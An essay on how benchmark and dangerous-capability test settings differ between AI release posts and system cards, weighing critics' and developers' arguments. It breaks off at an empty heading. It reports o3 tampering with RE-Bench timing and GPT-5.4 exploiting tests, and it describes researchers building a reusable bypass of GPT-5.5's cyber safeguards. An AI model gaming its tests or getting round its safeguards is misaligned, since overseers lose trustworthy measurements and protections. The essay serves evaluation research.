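# Test settings in AI launch claims and in dangerous-capability reports

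## Launch scores, safety reports and the settings behind them

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually describes what the model can do in two documents, a release post and a system card (which some developers call a model card). The release post presents the model to customers and the press, largely through scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks in fields such as coding or mathematics. The system card reports the model's safety testing, including dangerous-capability evaluations. These test whether the model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or whether it could automate AI research.

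A model's test score depends partly on how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and what software surrounds it. Developers choose these settings separately for the release post and the system card, so they may differ. The question is whether developers choose stronger settings when they advertise a model than when they check it for danger and, if so, how much the difference matters.

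### What each document claims

A launch claim is a capability score that a developer publishes when presenting a new model, to show what the model can do. OpenAI's release post for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, called the model the best for software engineering to date. Safety findings are often about what a model cannot do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three models in that family reaches the company's "High" capability threshold in AI self-improvement. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. A rule-out is a conclusion from test results that a model is below such a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains another rule-out, in which the company treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but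 not with novel ones.

(The division of labour is not perfectly clean. In the Astra release post OpenAI also reported how well the model turns known software flaws into working attacks, which is a dangerous-capability result in the middle of an advertisement.)

Launch claims and claims that rule out a dangerous capability need different evidence. A launch claim is true if the model can do the task under some setup within a customer's reach, so one good run under a stated setup is substantial evidence. A dangerous capability is ruled out only if the model stays below the threshold under every setup a relevant attacker could build. Testers can't try them all, so their results give only a lower bound on the model's best performance, which can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

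Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give on a task, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing power or further training. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that yields a lower score than it could reach under the conditions the claim is about. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the claim concerns capability. Under-elicitation does little public harm in a release post, because customers get a model somewhat better than advertised and the developer loses some sales. In a safety test, it can lead a developer to release a model above the capability threshold with safeguards meant for a weaker one, and the harm then falls on people who read neither the post nor the safety report.

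Weak elicitation in a safety test is sometimes fine. If a model scores near zero on an easier version of a test, the developer learns little by running the hard version with full elicitation. The developer can also leave a margin between the measured score and the threshold, but the margin has to cover the gap between decent and excellent elicitation, and nobody knows in advance how large that gap is.

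Even strong elicitation does not settle whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to work secretly against its developers. One of its objections is that the tests observe behaviour on specific tasks, while the safety claim is that a capability is absent from the model itself. Using the same settings for the launch scores and the safety report would not answer that objection.

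### Why the settings might differ

A high score in a release post helps a developer sell its model, but a high score on a dangerous-capability test can cost it money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy is to delay a release or add safeguards when it judges the risk unacceptable. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the "critical" cyber level for Astra, then unreleased, and it paused those activities with the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. The company that runs the tests and chooses their settings can therefore lose money if the result is unwelcome.

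*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by the model-evaluation researcher Lawrence Chan, gives an early example from a launch claim and another from a safety report. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it advertised a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using a prompt that had the model reason in steps. The rival models' scores listed beside it were obtained without such a prompt, and under those conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The second example is an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological weapon. The study split the task into five parts, and experts with access to the model did better on all five. According to Chan, the combined gains were statistically significant. OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests, which set a much stricter threshold for each, and reported no significant effect. That was a choice of statistics rather than of test settings.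 Corrections for multiple tests are ordinary practice, and the dispute is over whether five steps of one task count as five hypotheses. Both choices favoured OpenAI, but two hand-picked cases cannot show a pattern, and Chan warns that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception.

Some tests are weak for more mundane reasons. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it had run the safety tests on an earlier version that followed instructions less well. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who attributed this to the pace of releases and added that the tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off the models.

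Developers do not always follow the incentive, and it does not always point the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company with admitting this rather than dodging. A developer that misses a real danger risks its reputation, and an alarming cyber score can advertise a powerful model. The incentive argument is a good reason to compare the two sets of settings, but it is not evidence of what the comparison will show.

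### The settings one by one

Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Higher effort takes longer and costs more. Testers can get this setting wrong without noticing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B through several hosting companies. On one of them, the effort setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high".

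The token budget caps how much text the model may process or produce (a token is a word or a piece of one). Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run properly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and that some hosts allow fewer. An answer cut off at the limit usually counts as wrong. On long tasks, larger budgets may keep raising scores. When the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, the largest budget it tried. OpenAI advises evaluators to call the result in such cases a lower-bound estimate.

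Tools let the model run code, use a terminal or search the web. A score may be too low if the model is tested without internet access, which any real attacker has, and too high if the model has access and finds the test's answers online instead of working them out.

A harness (or scaffold) is the software that gives a model tools, memory and retries, and runs it in a loop. It passes the task to the model, carries out the action the model outputs, returns the result, and repeats this until the model finishes or the budget runs out. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context during a long run. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness makes up to an 11% difference for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI recommends a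 standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product for measuring what the best models can do. Ruling out a dangerous capability is closer to the second task, since an attacker has no reason to use the standard harness.

Whether refusals are active matters mostly for dangerous-capability tests, because models rarely refuse ordinary tasks such as fixing a bug. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a question about a pathogen scores zero on it even if it knows the answer. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

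The model itself may decline a request, or separate classifiers may block the exchange. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the same underlying model with the classifiers off, with no biological safeguards, and with the full protections of the public product. An early variant with only the classifiers off rarely refused requests about evading screening, while the fully protected variants refused every time. The unprotected result is relevant to theft of the model or a determined effort to break its safeguards, and the protected result is relevant to ordinary use of the product.

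Small weaknesses in several settings can combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this by multiplying the share of a model's performance that each setting keeps. Nine settings at 95% together keep 63%, and nine at 90% keep 39%. The paper points out that real settings are not independent, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so these figures show how losses can compound but are not estimates of the actual loss.

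### Many attempts at one task

The number of attempts needs more care, because the same ten attempts give very different scores depending on how the tester combines them. The most generous method is pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that is now standard. Run the model n times on a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. Then

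pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k runs drawn at random contain no success. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the expected value of the fraction is exactly (1−p)^k, so the estimator is unbiased. The obvious shortcut, putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1−p)^k, comes out too low on average, because that curve bends downward.

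If a model solves a task 10% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. (With 20 successes in 200 runs, the estimator gives 66%.) A benchmark with an average score of 10% may not show the same increase. If the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score with ten attempts per task is still 10%.

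Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best attempt. A version of OpenAI's early Codex model solved 37.7% of their coding tasks with one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the hidden tests to pick from a hundred. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without seeing the tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on being able to recognise a correct solution.

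Consensus@k needs no such ability. The tester takes the most common of k answers as the model's answer and scores only that. Suppose again that the right answer turns up 10% of the time. If every wrong answer is less common than that, the consensus will be right given enough attempts. If a single wrong answer turns up 30% of the time, more attempts make the consensus more likely to be wrong. Extra attempts can therefore lower a model's consensus@k, though they can never lower its true pass@k. The method also needs answers that a program can count as identical, such as a number or a letter, which rules out most essays and lab protocols. Consensus is one form of parallel test-time compute, which means running several lines of reasoning on one question and combining them or choosing among them.

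Whether pass@10 or a single attempt suits a safety test depends on what the attacker can check. An attacker who asks for a software exploit ten times can run all ten versions and keep the one that works, so pass@10 fits that case fairly well. A single attempt is the closer match when the attacker has ten different lab protocols and no easy way to tell which one works.

Repeated attempts also limit what a score of zero can show. A hundred failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of about 3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a related point about harmful behaviour in general. If the true rate is low enough, no test with a budget like today's can establish from null results alone that the behaviour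 is absent. Whether any given danger is that rare is an open question.

### Four situations that look alike

A settings mismatch is a difference between the test settings behind a launch claim and those behind a safety finding about the same model. Critics and developers can easily misunderstand each other because the term covers four different situations.

A mismatch in settings between launch claims and safety reports is clearest when a developer reports the same test with different settings in each. If the release post reports a coding benchmark at maximum effort and the safety report gives the same benchmark at lower effort, readers can subtract one score from the other to measure the mismatch directly, provided that the model version and scoring are the same.

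A developer may also sell a configuration that it never tested for danger. With GPT-5, OpenAI offered ChatGPT users a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which applies parallel test-time compute to its reasoning model. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the ordinary version's results strong proxies. Readers therefore can't compare safety scores between the two settings, and the dispute is over whether the proxy is good enough.

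Launch announcements and safety reports often have no test in common. A mathematics score based on the consensus of many attempts and a biology score from single attempts differ in subject as well as settings, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of elicitation. Readers can still check whether each test's settings fit the claim it is used to support. For a biology test, that means checking whether the elicitation matches what a real attacker could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses this as one of its criteria for grading developers' safety policies.

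Sometimes the settings are missing. Gringras and Salahshoor found that, among academic papers that test reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts disclose whether reasoning was on or off. Their sample covers research papers, not developers' system cards, so the figure doesn't show how often developers disclose the setting. An undisclosed setting may have been weak or strong, so its absence doesn't prove a mismatch, but it does prevent outsiders from checking for one. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to report the reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, token budget and number of attempts alongside the score.

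## The critics' case that safety tests understate what models can do

Some critics argue that developers test for danger with weak settings, and that the results therefore can't support the conclusions developers draw from them. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) makes this case against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety. He published the analysis in June 2025, when its companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, was still in beta. Set out in steps, his argument about settings goes like this:

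1. Developers conclude that a model is below a capability threshold partly because it scored low on their tests.
2. They ran those tests with weaker settings than a determined user would have.
3. They know how to get higher scores.
4. They publish too little about their settings for outsiders to estimate how much higher the scores could go.

The low scores therefore don't justify ruling out dangerous capabilities. Whether developers know how to test better affects how much blame they deserve, but not this conclusion, because a score that is too low by accident is just as misleading. Keeping the test settings secret matters because readers who knew them could correct the scores themselves.

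The failures Stein-Perlman has in mind are often mundane. A tester leaves out a tool the task needs, or the model gives up early or puts a correct answer in the wrong format. A real user would notice such problems and fix them.

### Scores without thresholds

Stein-Perlman's main complaint, which doesn't concern test settings, is that developers publish scores that look high without explaining why those scores mean the model is safe. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its reasoning model o3. The model came close to the ceiling on one and matched or beat human experts on the rest, yet OpenAI said it was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On cyberattacks, OpenAI wrote that its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep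 Research agent had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what score would have worried it.

When a company doesn't say what score would count as dangerous, it is harder to judge how much weak test settings matter. Sloppy elicitation probably does no harm if a model scores 20% and the danger line is at 90%. But if the model scores 70% and outsiders don't know where the line is, even a small understatement could hide that the model has crossed it. Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber scores look low enough to suggest safety, but objects that the company doesn't say what would change its mind.

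Anthropic published more thresholds than the other two. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it set two thresholds for a long virology task: a score below 50% would rule out the dangerous level, and one above 80% would indicate it. The model scored 69.7%, and Anthropic wrote that the test alone was not conclusive. In the same card, it called its set of laboratory-skill questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the dangerous level. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's next card, for Claude 4, reported only that the new models were below the threshold on those questions and didn't mention the earlier judgement.

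### The RE-Bench gap

His most striking example of weak elicitation comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems built by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Each problem takes a skilled person several hours. In one, the model must speed up a training script without changing its output. In another, it must build a language model without basic operations such as division. A score of 0 means the model did not improve on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means its result matched a human expert's.

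Stein-Perlman reports that on four of the seven problems, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6 (the informal name for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet). METR had earlier got 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same four problems. Anthropic's scores for the two models thus differed by about 0.03, much less than the 0.30 difference between its score for Sonnet 3.6 and METR's.

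The card supports part of this. Anthropic gives 0.2386 for Sonnet 3.7, describes the gain over the older model as within the noise, and shows the older model's results in a chart without stating an average. The 0.21 and 0.51 are Stein-Perlman's figures. Anthropic also calls its four problems a "modified" subset and says "the scores we measure are not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it says it aims to reduce in a future release.

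That explanation could be right. Some of these problems reward faster code, so different hardware might change the score even if the model writes the same program. Stein-Perlman assumes the real cause is worse elicitation at Anthropic. He allows there might be a good reason for it, but thinks the company should have given one. The 0.30 figure is the combined effect of everything that differed between the two organisations, and nobody has published a breakdown. The average also covers only four problems, so one unusual result could shift it a lot.

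Even a fully elicited score might not have changed Anthropic's conclusion, because the company set no danger threshold for this test and 0.51 is still about half of what the expert solution earns. But the gap shows that Anthropic's number was a poor guide to what Sonnet 3.6 could do when others ran it, and ruling out a dangerous capability requires knowing that.

### Google's recalculation

Google DeepMind's RE-Bench result changed much more, and the company supplied both numbers itself. According to Stein-Perlman, it first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting one attempt per problem, and later about 0.72, after recalculating to allow several attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, gives a corrected figure of 0.73 for the March version of the model. In a note in the card, Google explains that it recalculated the result "using METR's methodology"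 and mentions no change in the model's prompts or tools.

Scoring alone can have such a large effect. Suppose a model matches the expert on 15% of its attempts at a problem and fails completely on the rest. Its average score is 0.15. If the tester keeps the best of eight independent attempts, the expected score is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 0.73. RE-Bench gives partial credit, so this example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what Google did.

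Google corrected the number but kept its argument. The updated card still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and still bases the safety conclusion on its "poor median performance". A typical attempt may be poor while the best of several is good, so the conclusion depends on which of the two is relevant to the danger. Google was ruling out two thresholds: full automation of AI research at a competitive cost, and a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for instance to twice its recent rate. It had no dedicated test for the acceleration threshold. Instead, it reasoned that a model this weak on RE-Bench could hardly speed up research much, which depends on the score being low.

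For this kind of work the higher number seems closer to real use, because an engineer who wants a faster script can time eight versions and keep the fastest. In Google's favor, eight attempts cost about eight times as much as one, which matters for a threshold defined partly by cost, and RE-Bench covers only a subset of the skills that AI research requires, according to the card. So a score of 0.73 doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could automate AI research, but it makes weakness on RE-Bench a worse reason to believe that it couldn't.

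The recalculation also makes it harder to compare Anthropic's result with METR's. If METR's method credits the best of several attempts, and Anthropic's 0.2386 is a plain average, then part of the gap for Sonnet 3.6 may come from how the two organisations combined attempts rather than from better prompts or tools at METR. Critics would still reasonably call a single attempt a weak setting, but Anthropic could fix that by applying a different formula to runs it already had.

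### From ten tries to an average

Anthropic originally planned to give models ten tries at each task when testing whether they could act autonomously. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the September 2023 document that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards, described five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once, and would reach the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic's reason was that a model that succeeds even one time in ten could probably be made far more reliable without much effort.

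The rest of the protocol was demanding too. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time, and called for a person to read the transcripts and catch failures caused by the test setup. It wanted testers to use the best elicitation techniques known at the time, including fine-tuning. Anthropic would stop offering a model to new customers if it found that the model had been under-elicited and could pass.

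A later Anthropic evaluation report, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum discussion of the policy, kept the ten-tries rule. By the time of the Sonnet 3.7 system card, the rule was gone from the AI research tests. Stein-Perlman writes that Anthropic and OpenAI give the model only one attempt on such tasks. That needs some qualification for Anthropic, which ran the model many times and averaged the results but no longer gave credit for succeeding once. Anthropic had also replaced the 2023 tasks, so no test has a score under both rules.

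The card contains enough data to apply the 2023 rule to one of the new tests, in which the model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic set the danger threshold at success in 20% of trials. Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. With the standard pass@k estimator, 4 successes in 30 trials imply an 82% chance of at least one success in ten, so the model would probably have passed this task under the 2023 rule.

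The card's main coding test is harder to convert. Anthropic used 42 of the more difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified and required an average pass rate above 50%. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 23% over 20 attempts. Ten tries would leave it at 23% if it solved the same problems every time, but would raise it to about 93% if its chance were equal on every problem. A reader therefore can't determine from the average alone whether the model would score above 50% under the old rule.

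The stricter count can be defended. Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was that a model could "reliably" do most tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours, and a worker who succeeds one time in ten is not reliable. The average is a sensible measure of whether a model can replace a junior researcher today. The 2023 rule was instead about how close the model was to that point after a little more training, which a company also needs to know if it has to prepare safeguards in advance. In the card's discussion of these tests, Anthropic doesn't explain why it stopped checking this.

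Even after the change, Anthropic allowed multiple attempts in some of its danger tests. The same card reports cyber results with between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, the company says it sampled many answers and selected among them, used extended reasoning throughout, and tested a helpful-only model when one was available. Those are strong settings, and Anthropic applied them to the dangers that people outside the company worry about most.

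### How far the examples reach

Stein-Perlman concludes that reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than the true ones, but he calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. He also says that the parts of elicitation outsiders can see are "sometimes good and sometimes bad". A handful of cases chosen because they are bad can't establish his conclusion as a general rule, though they do show that large understatements occur at serious companies and that readers can't tell from the companies' reports which results are affected. That may be enough to challenge a developer's claim to have ruled out a capability, because it is up to the developer to support that claim. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that nobody can truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do.

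One of Stein-Perlman's examples shows that an invalid test can still lead to the right conclusion. Meta had concluded from low scores that its models were far from dangerous at hacking. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks that the model did lack dangerous cyber capabilities but that Meta's evidence for this was worthless.

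Developers also leave safety margins that might cover some under-elicitation. Google sets "alert thresholds" well below its real ones, and it planned more frequent testing after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks. But these margins also have to cover the progress models make between tests. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective training compute and planned to test after every fourfold increase. Just before a test was due, that would leave a factor of 1.5 for all measurement error combined.

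A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post objected that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, because real work requires a model to handle very large amounts of context and to learn as it goes, and current tests rarely do. If so, this could offset the understatement that critics describe, but not necessarily, since an attacker's task may be as short and self-contained as a benchmark problem.

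The main limitation of Stein-Perlman's examples for studying launch claims is that none compares a safety score with an advertised score. The RE-Bench example compares a developer's result with an outside evaluator's, the Gemini example compares a developer's figure with its own corrected figure, and the ten-tries example compares a developer's testing with its own earlier plan. A company that elicits capabilities poorly in all its tests would produce all three examples, and so would one that saves its best work for marketing.

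The second explanation is plausible because the same companies used stronger methods when they presented the same models. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describes how, for the launch, Anthropic had the model produce 256 answers to each question on some science and mathematics tests and used a scoring model to pick the best. Anthropic reported these results alongside ordinary single-attempt ones. For Gemini's advertised SWE-bench score, Google drew several solutions per problem and let the model choose among them. The developers therefore knew how to use extra attempts to raise scores. Critics make a related complaint about "Pro" versions that companies sell without separate danger tests. Developers answer that launch tests and danger tests serve different purposes, which could justify different settings.

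### What has changed since

Developers' documents have since changed in ways relevant to this criticism, though not necessarily in response to it. The Claude 4 card lists both automated AI research tests and a survey of how Anthropic's staff use the model. Staff can retry, correct and prompt the model as they like, so their reports depend less on a tester's choice of settings, but more on the judgement of the developer's employees. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Later that month it rewrote its policy and committed to publishing Risk Reports covering all its deployed models.

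By May 2026 the form of the claim had also changed, with Anthropic concluding that Claude Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Weak elicitation undermines such a comparison less, because the same weak settings would lower both models' scores. The claim is still vulnerable if Anthropic misjudged the stronger model, and Stein-Perlman had objected to a similar comparison in 2025, when Anthropic stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected one of the settings in it from a limit of one million tokens to an unlimited budget, an error that readers could hardly have found themselves.

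Outsiders with access to confidential material can check more. METR published a review of the testing methodology for OpenAI's gpt-oss models in October 2025, and it has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models sabotage work. Such reviews help address the critics' complaint about hidden settings, but only for documents that developers open to review.

RE-Bench is now of little use for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which compiles pass-or-fail results from METR's published runs, lists a success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with the fractional scores of 2025, but no choice of settings would now make the best models look weak on these seven problems. In some areas, developers have stopped claiming that their models are too weak to be dangerous, as Anthropic has with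 Opus 5.5 on known chemical and biological weapons. An understated score can therefore do harm mainly where a developer still claims that its model lacks a capability.

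## The developers' case that the two kinds of test have different purposes

The developers' defence starts from the point that whether a test's settings are good enough depends on what the result is meant to show. They have mostly explained their settings in passing, in system cards and in OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators, so some parts of the argument here are reconstructed.

### Three kinds of claim

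In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI distinguished three kinds of claim that an evaluation can support, each of which needs its own settings:

| Claim | What it asserts | Settings it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation | A system can do tasks of a certain type when the setup brings out its strongest credible performance | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have |
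| Controlled comparison | One system does better than another under a shared setup | The same tasks, scoring and budget for all, with one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| Safeguard robustness | A system's protections hold against a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack by a specified kind of adversary |

OpenAI gives METR's "time horizon" as an example of a comparison that needs fixed settings. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch, and it retested models after expanding the tasks and changing its testing software. If every model had a custom harness, a higher score could mean a better model or just a better harness. But OpenAI acknowledges that a standard harness can understate what a model can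 do.

Safeguard tests need yet another kind of setup. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber protections, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. They found a bypass that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. That harness would not be useful in a launch benchmark. OpenAI also warns against the opposite error, giving the attack too large a budget, which overstates how likely or severe the problem is.

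OpenAI wrote this for outside evaluators and didn't apply it to its own release posts, but it's easy to see how it would apply. A launch table that puts a new model beside its rivals is a controlled comparison, so it needs to use the same settings for every model. A safety test has a different purpose and can reasonably use different settings.

A rule-out is a claim about capability, so under OpenAI's own table it calls for the strongest credible elicitation, while a comparison can use less. The three-way distinction therefore justifies a safety test that is stronger than the launch test, but not a weak safety test alongside a launch score obtained at maximum effort.

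One exception is that system cards also compare a new model with its predecessors, and old settings are useful for that even if better ones exist. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept applying its benchmarks for a biology task to the original scores, partly for consistency with earlier cards, although it had found newer scores that better separate recent models. This is adequate for concluding that a model is not much stronger than the last one, but it is weaker support for concluding that the model is not dangerous.

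### Where the safety test is the generous one

Developers don't always use the weaker settings in safety tests. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published a review of how seven developers elicited capabilities in their safety tests. For OpenAI's o3 it lists pass@12 on capture-the-flag hacking challenges and consensus@32 on multiple-choice biology questions. For Anthropic it lists pass@30 on hacking challenges and, as one biology example, pass@5 on long virology tasks. Both companies tested helpful-only models.

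These are generous numbers of attempts. If a model solves a challenge once in twenty independent tries, it has a 46% chance of getting credit under pass@12 and a 79% chance under pass@30. (Consensus@32 is less clearly generous, since extra attempts can also lower it.)

OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini (2025) describes hacking challenges in which the models had a Linux machine with standard hacking tools. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times to compute pass@12, and o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges with twelve attempts. OpenAI also had the models attack a simulated online shop, and gave them more help than any customer's setup would. In one configuration the models got a rough plan of the attack, and in another they got partial code for carrying it out. No model succeeded in twelve attempts on its own or with the plan, but o3 and o4-mini often succeeded with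 the code.

Using helpful-only models can also change test results a lot. On questions about planning a biological attack, the versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI was about to release refused all those about operational planning. The helpful-only versions answered them and scored above 20% in every category.

The Future of Life Institute also notes limits to these generous test settings. OpenAI's self-improvement tests often used pass@1, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported fine-tuning a model for the specific domain under test, although Anthropic's 2023 policy had listed this as an elicitation technique. The review found no mention of parallel compute, tools or special model versions for Google DeepMind and Meta, and no tests at all for DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. On the published record, as of mid-2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic, out of the seven companies, could therefore use this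 defence.

OpenAI gives a reason for using pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, which the o3 card includes as a self-improvement test. Hidden tests determine whether a repair is correct, and a real software engineer has to make the change "without knowing the correct tests ahead of time". Counting the best of several attempts would mean using the hidden tests to choose among them, which the model can't do. Hacking is different because the attacker can tell which attempt worked. OpenAI doesn't draw this contrast itself, but the contrast makes the mix of pass@12 and pass@1 look principled rather than opportunistic.

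The argument is less convincing for AI research in general, because a company can often test several versions and keep the best, as with the faster scripts in RE-Bench. OpenAI also used a single attempt at high reasoning effort for PaperBench, which requires a model to reproduce a published research paper from scratch, and o3 scored 18%. OpenAI concluded from poor results on such open-ended tasks that its models lacked the capabilities for the High level, but noted in the same card that its evaluations are a lower bound on what the models could do.

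Anthropic later used strong elicitation to test AI research ability. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, an experimental scaffold let that model speed up a program by a factor of 427. Anthropic associated a factor of 300 with about 40 hours of expert work. The strong setting served its purpose by producing a high score, but with that score the test could no longer help rule out the capability. According to the analysis, Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people.

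### Restrictions that protect the test

Some test settings look weak because a stronger one would spoil the measurement. OpenAI reported only results without browsing for its hacking challenges, which were public, and for PaperBench, whose tasks come from published papers. It also withheld browsing in a test where models had to reproduce its own engineers' code changes, so that its internal code wouldn't leak onto the internet.

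A higher score can also be less accurate. METR found that o3 tampered with the scoring of one RE-Bench problem in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer so that its program appeared to finish almost instantly. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the test. Best-of-many scoring makes this problem worse because one undetected cheat among the attempts earns full marks.

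These are good reasons, but the restricted score still doesn't measure what an attacker with a web browser could do. The o3 card reports that o3 with browsing and without refusals was the only OpenAI model tested that beat the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about faulty lab protocols. OpenAI had adapted the questions from a public dataset, so contamination could explain some of that advantage. On a separate set of questions that OpenAI and a partner had written and never published, browsing added 7% for o3 and nothing for o4-mini.

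If the questions are unpublished, a developer can allow browsing with little risk that the model will find the answers. A developer with only public tasks has to choose between allowing browsing, which may make the score too high, and blocking it, which may make the score too low. A score that is too low is the more dangerous mistake when the test is meant to rule out a capability.

### When a higher score changes no decision

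Developers make a different argument about dangers they already assume are present. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to treat their strongest models as possibly able to help extremists make biological weapons. Once a company has done this and added the safeguards its policy requires, it gains little from getting the model to score a few points higher on the test.

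Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use known weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed. The test scores also suggest that it passes. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on a virology exam where experts averaged 0.221.

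More attempts or a better harness could only have raised these scores, and the CB-1 safeguards would have stayed the same. Anthropic itself says it may "spend less time discussing" whether a model has crossed a threshold if the mitigations for that threshold are already in place. It also says it may skip expensive studies for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

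This is a sound argument about where to spend testing effort if the only decision is whether to switch the safeguards on. It doesn't settle how strong the safeguards need to be. Jailbreaking a model that helps a novice a lot does more damage than jailbreaking one that helps only slightly, and a developer that stops measuring carefully above the threshold will know less about which kind of model it has.

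### The rule-outs that remain

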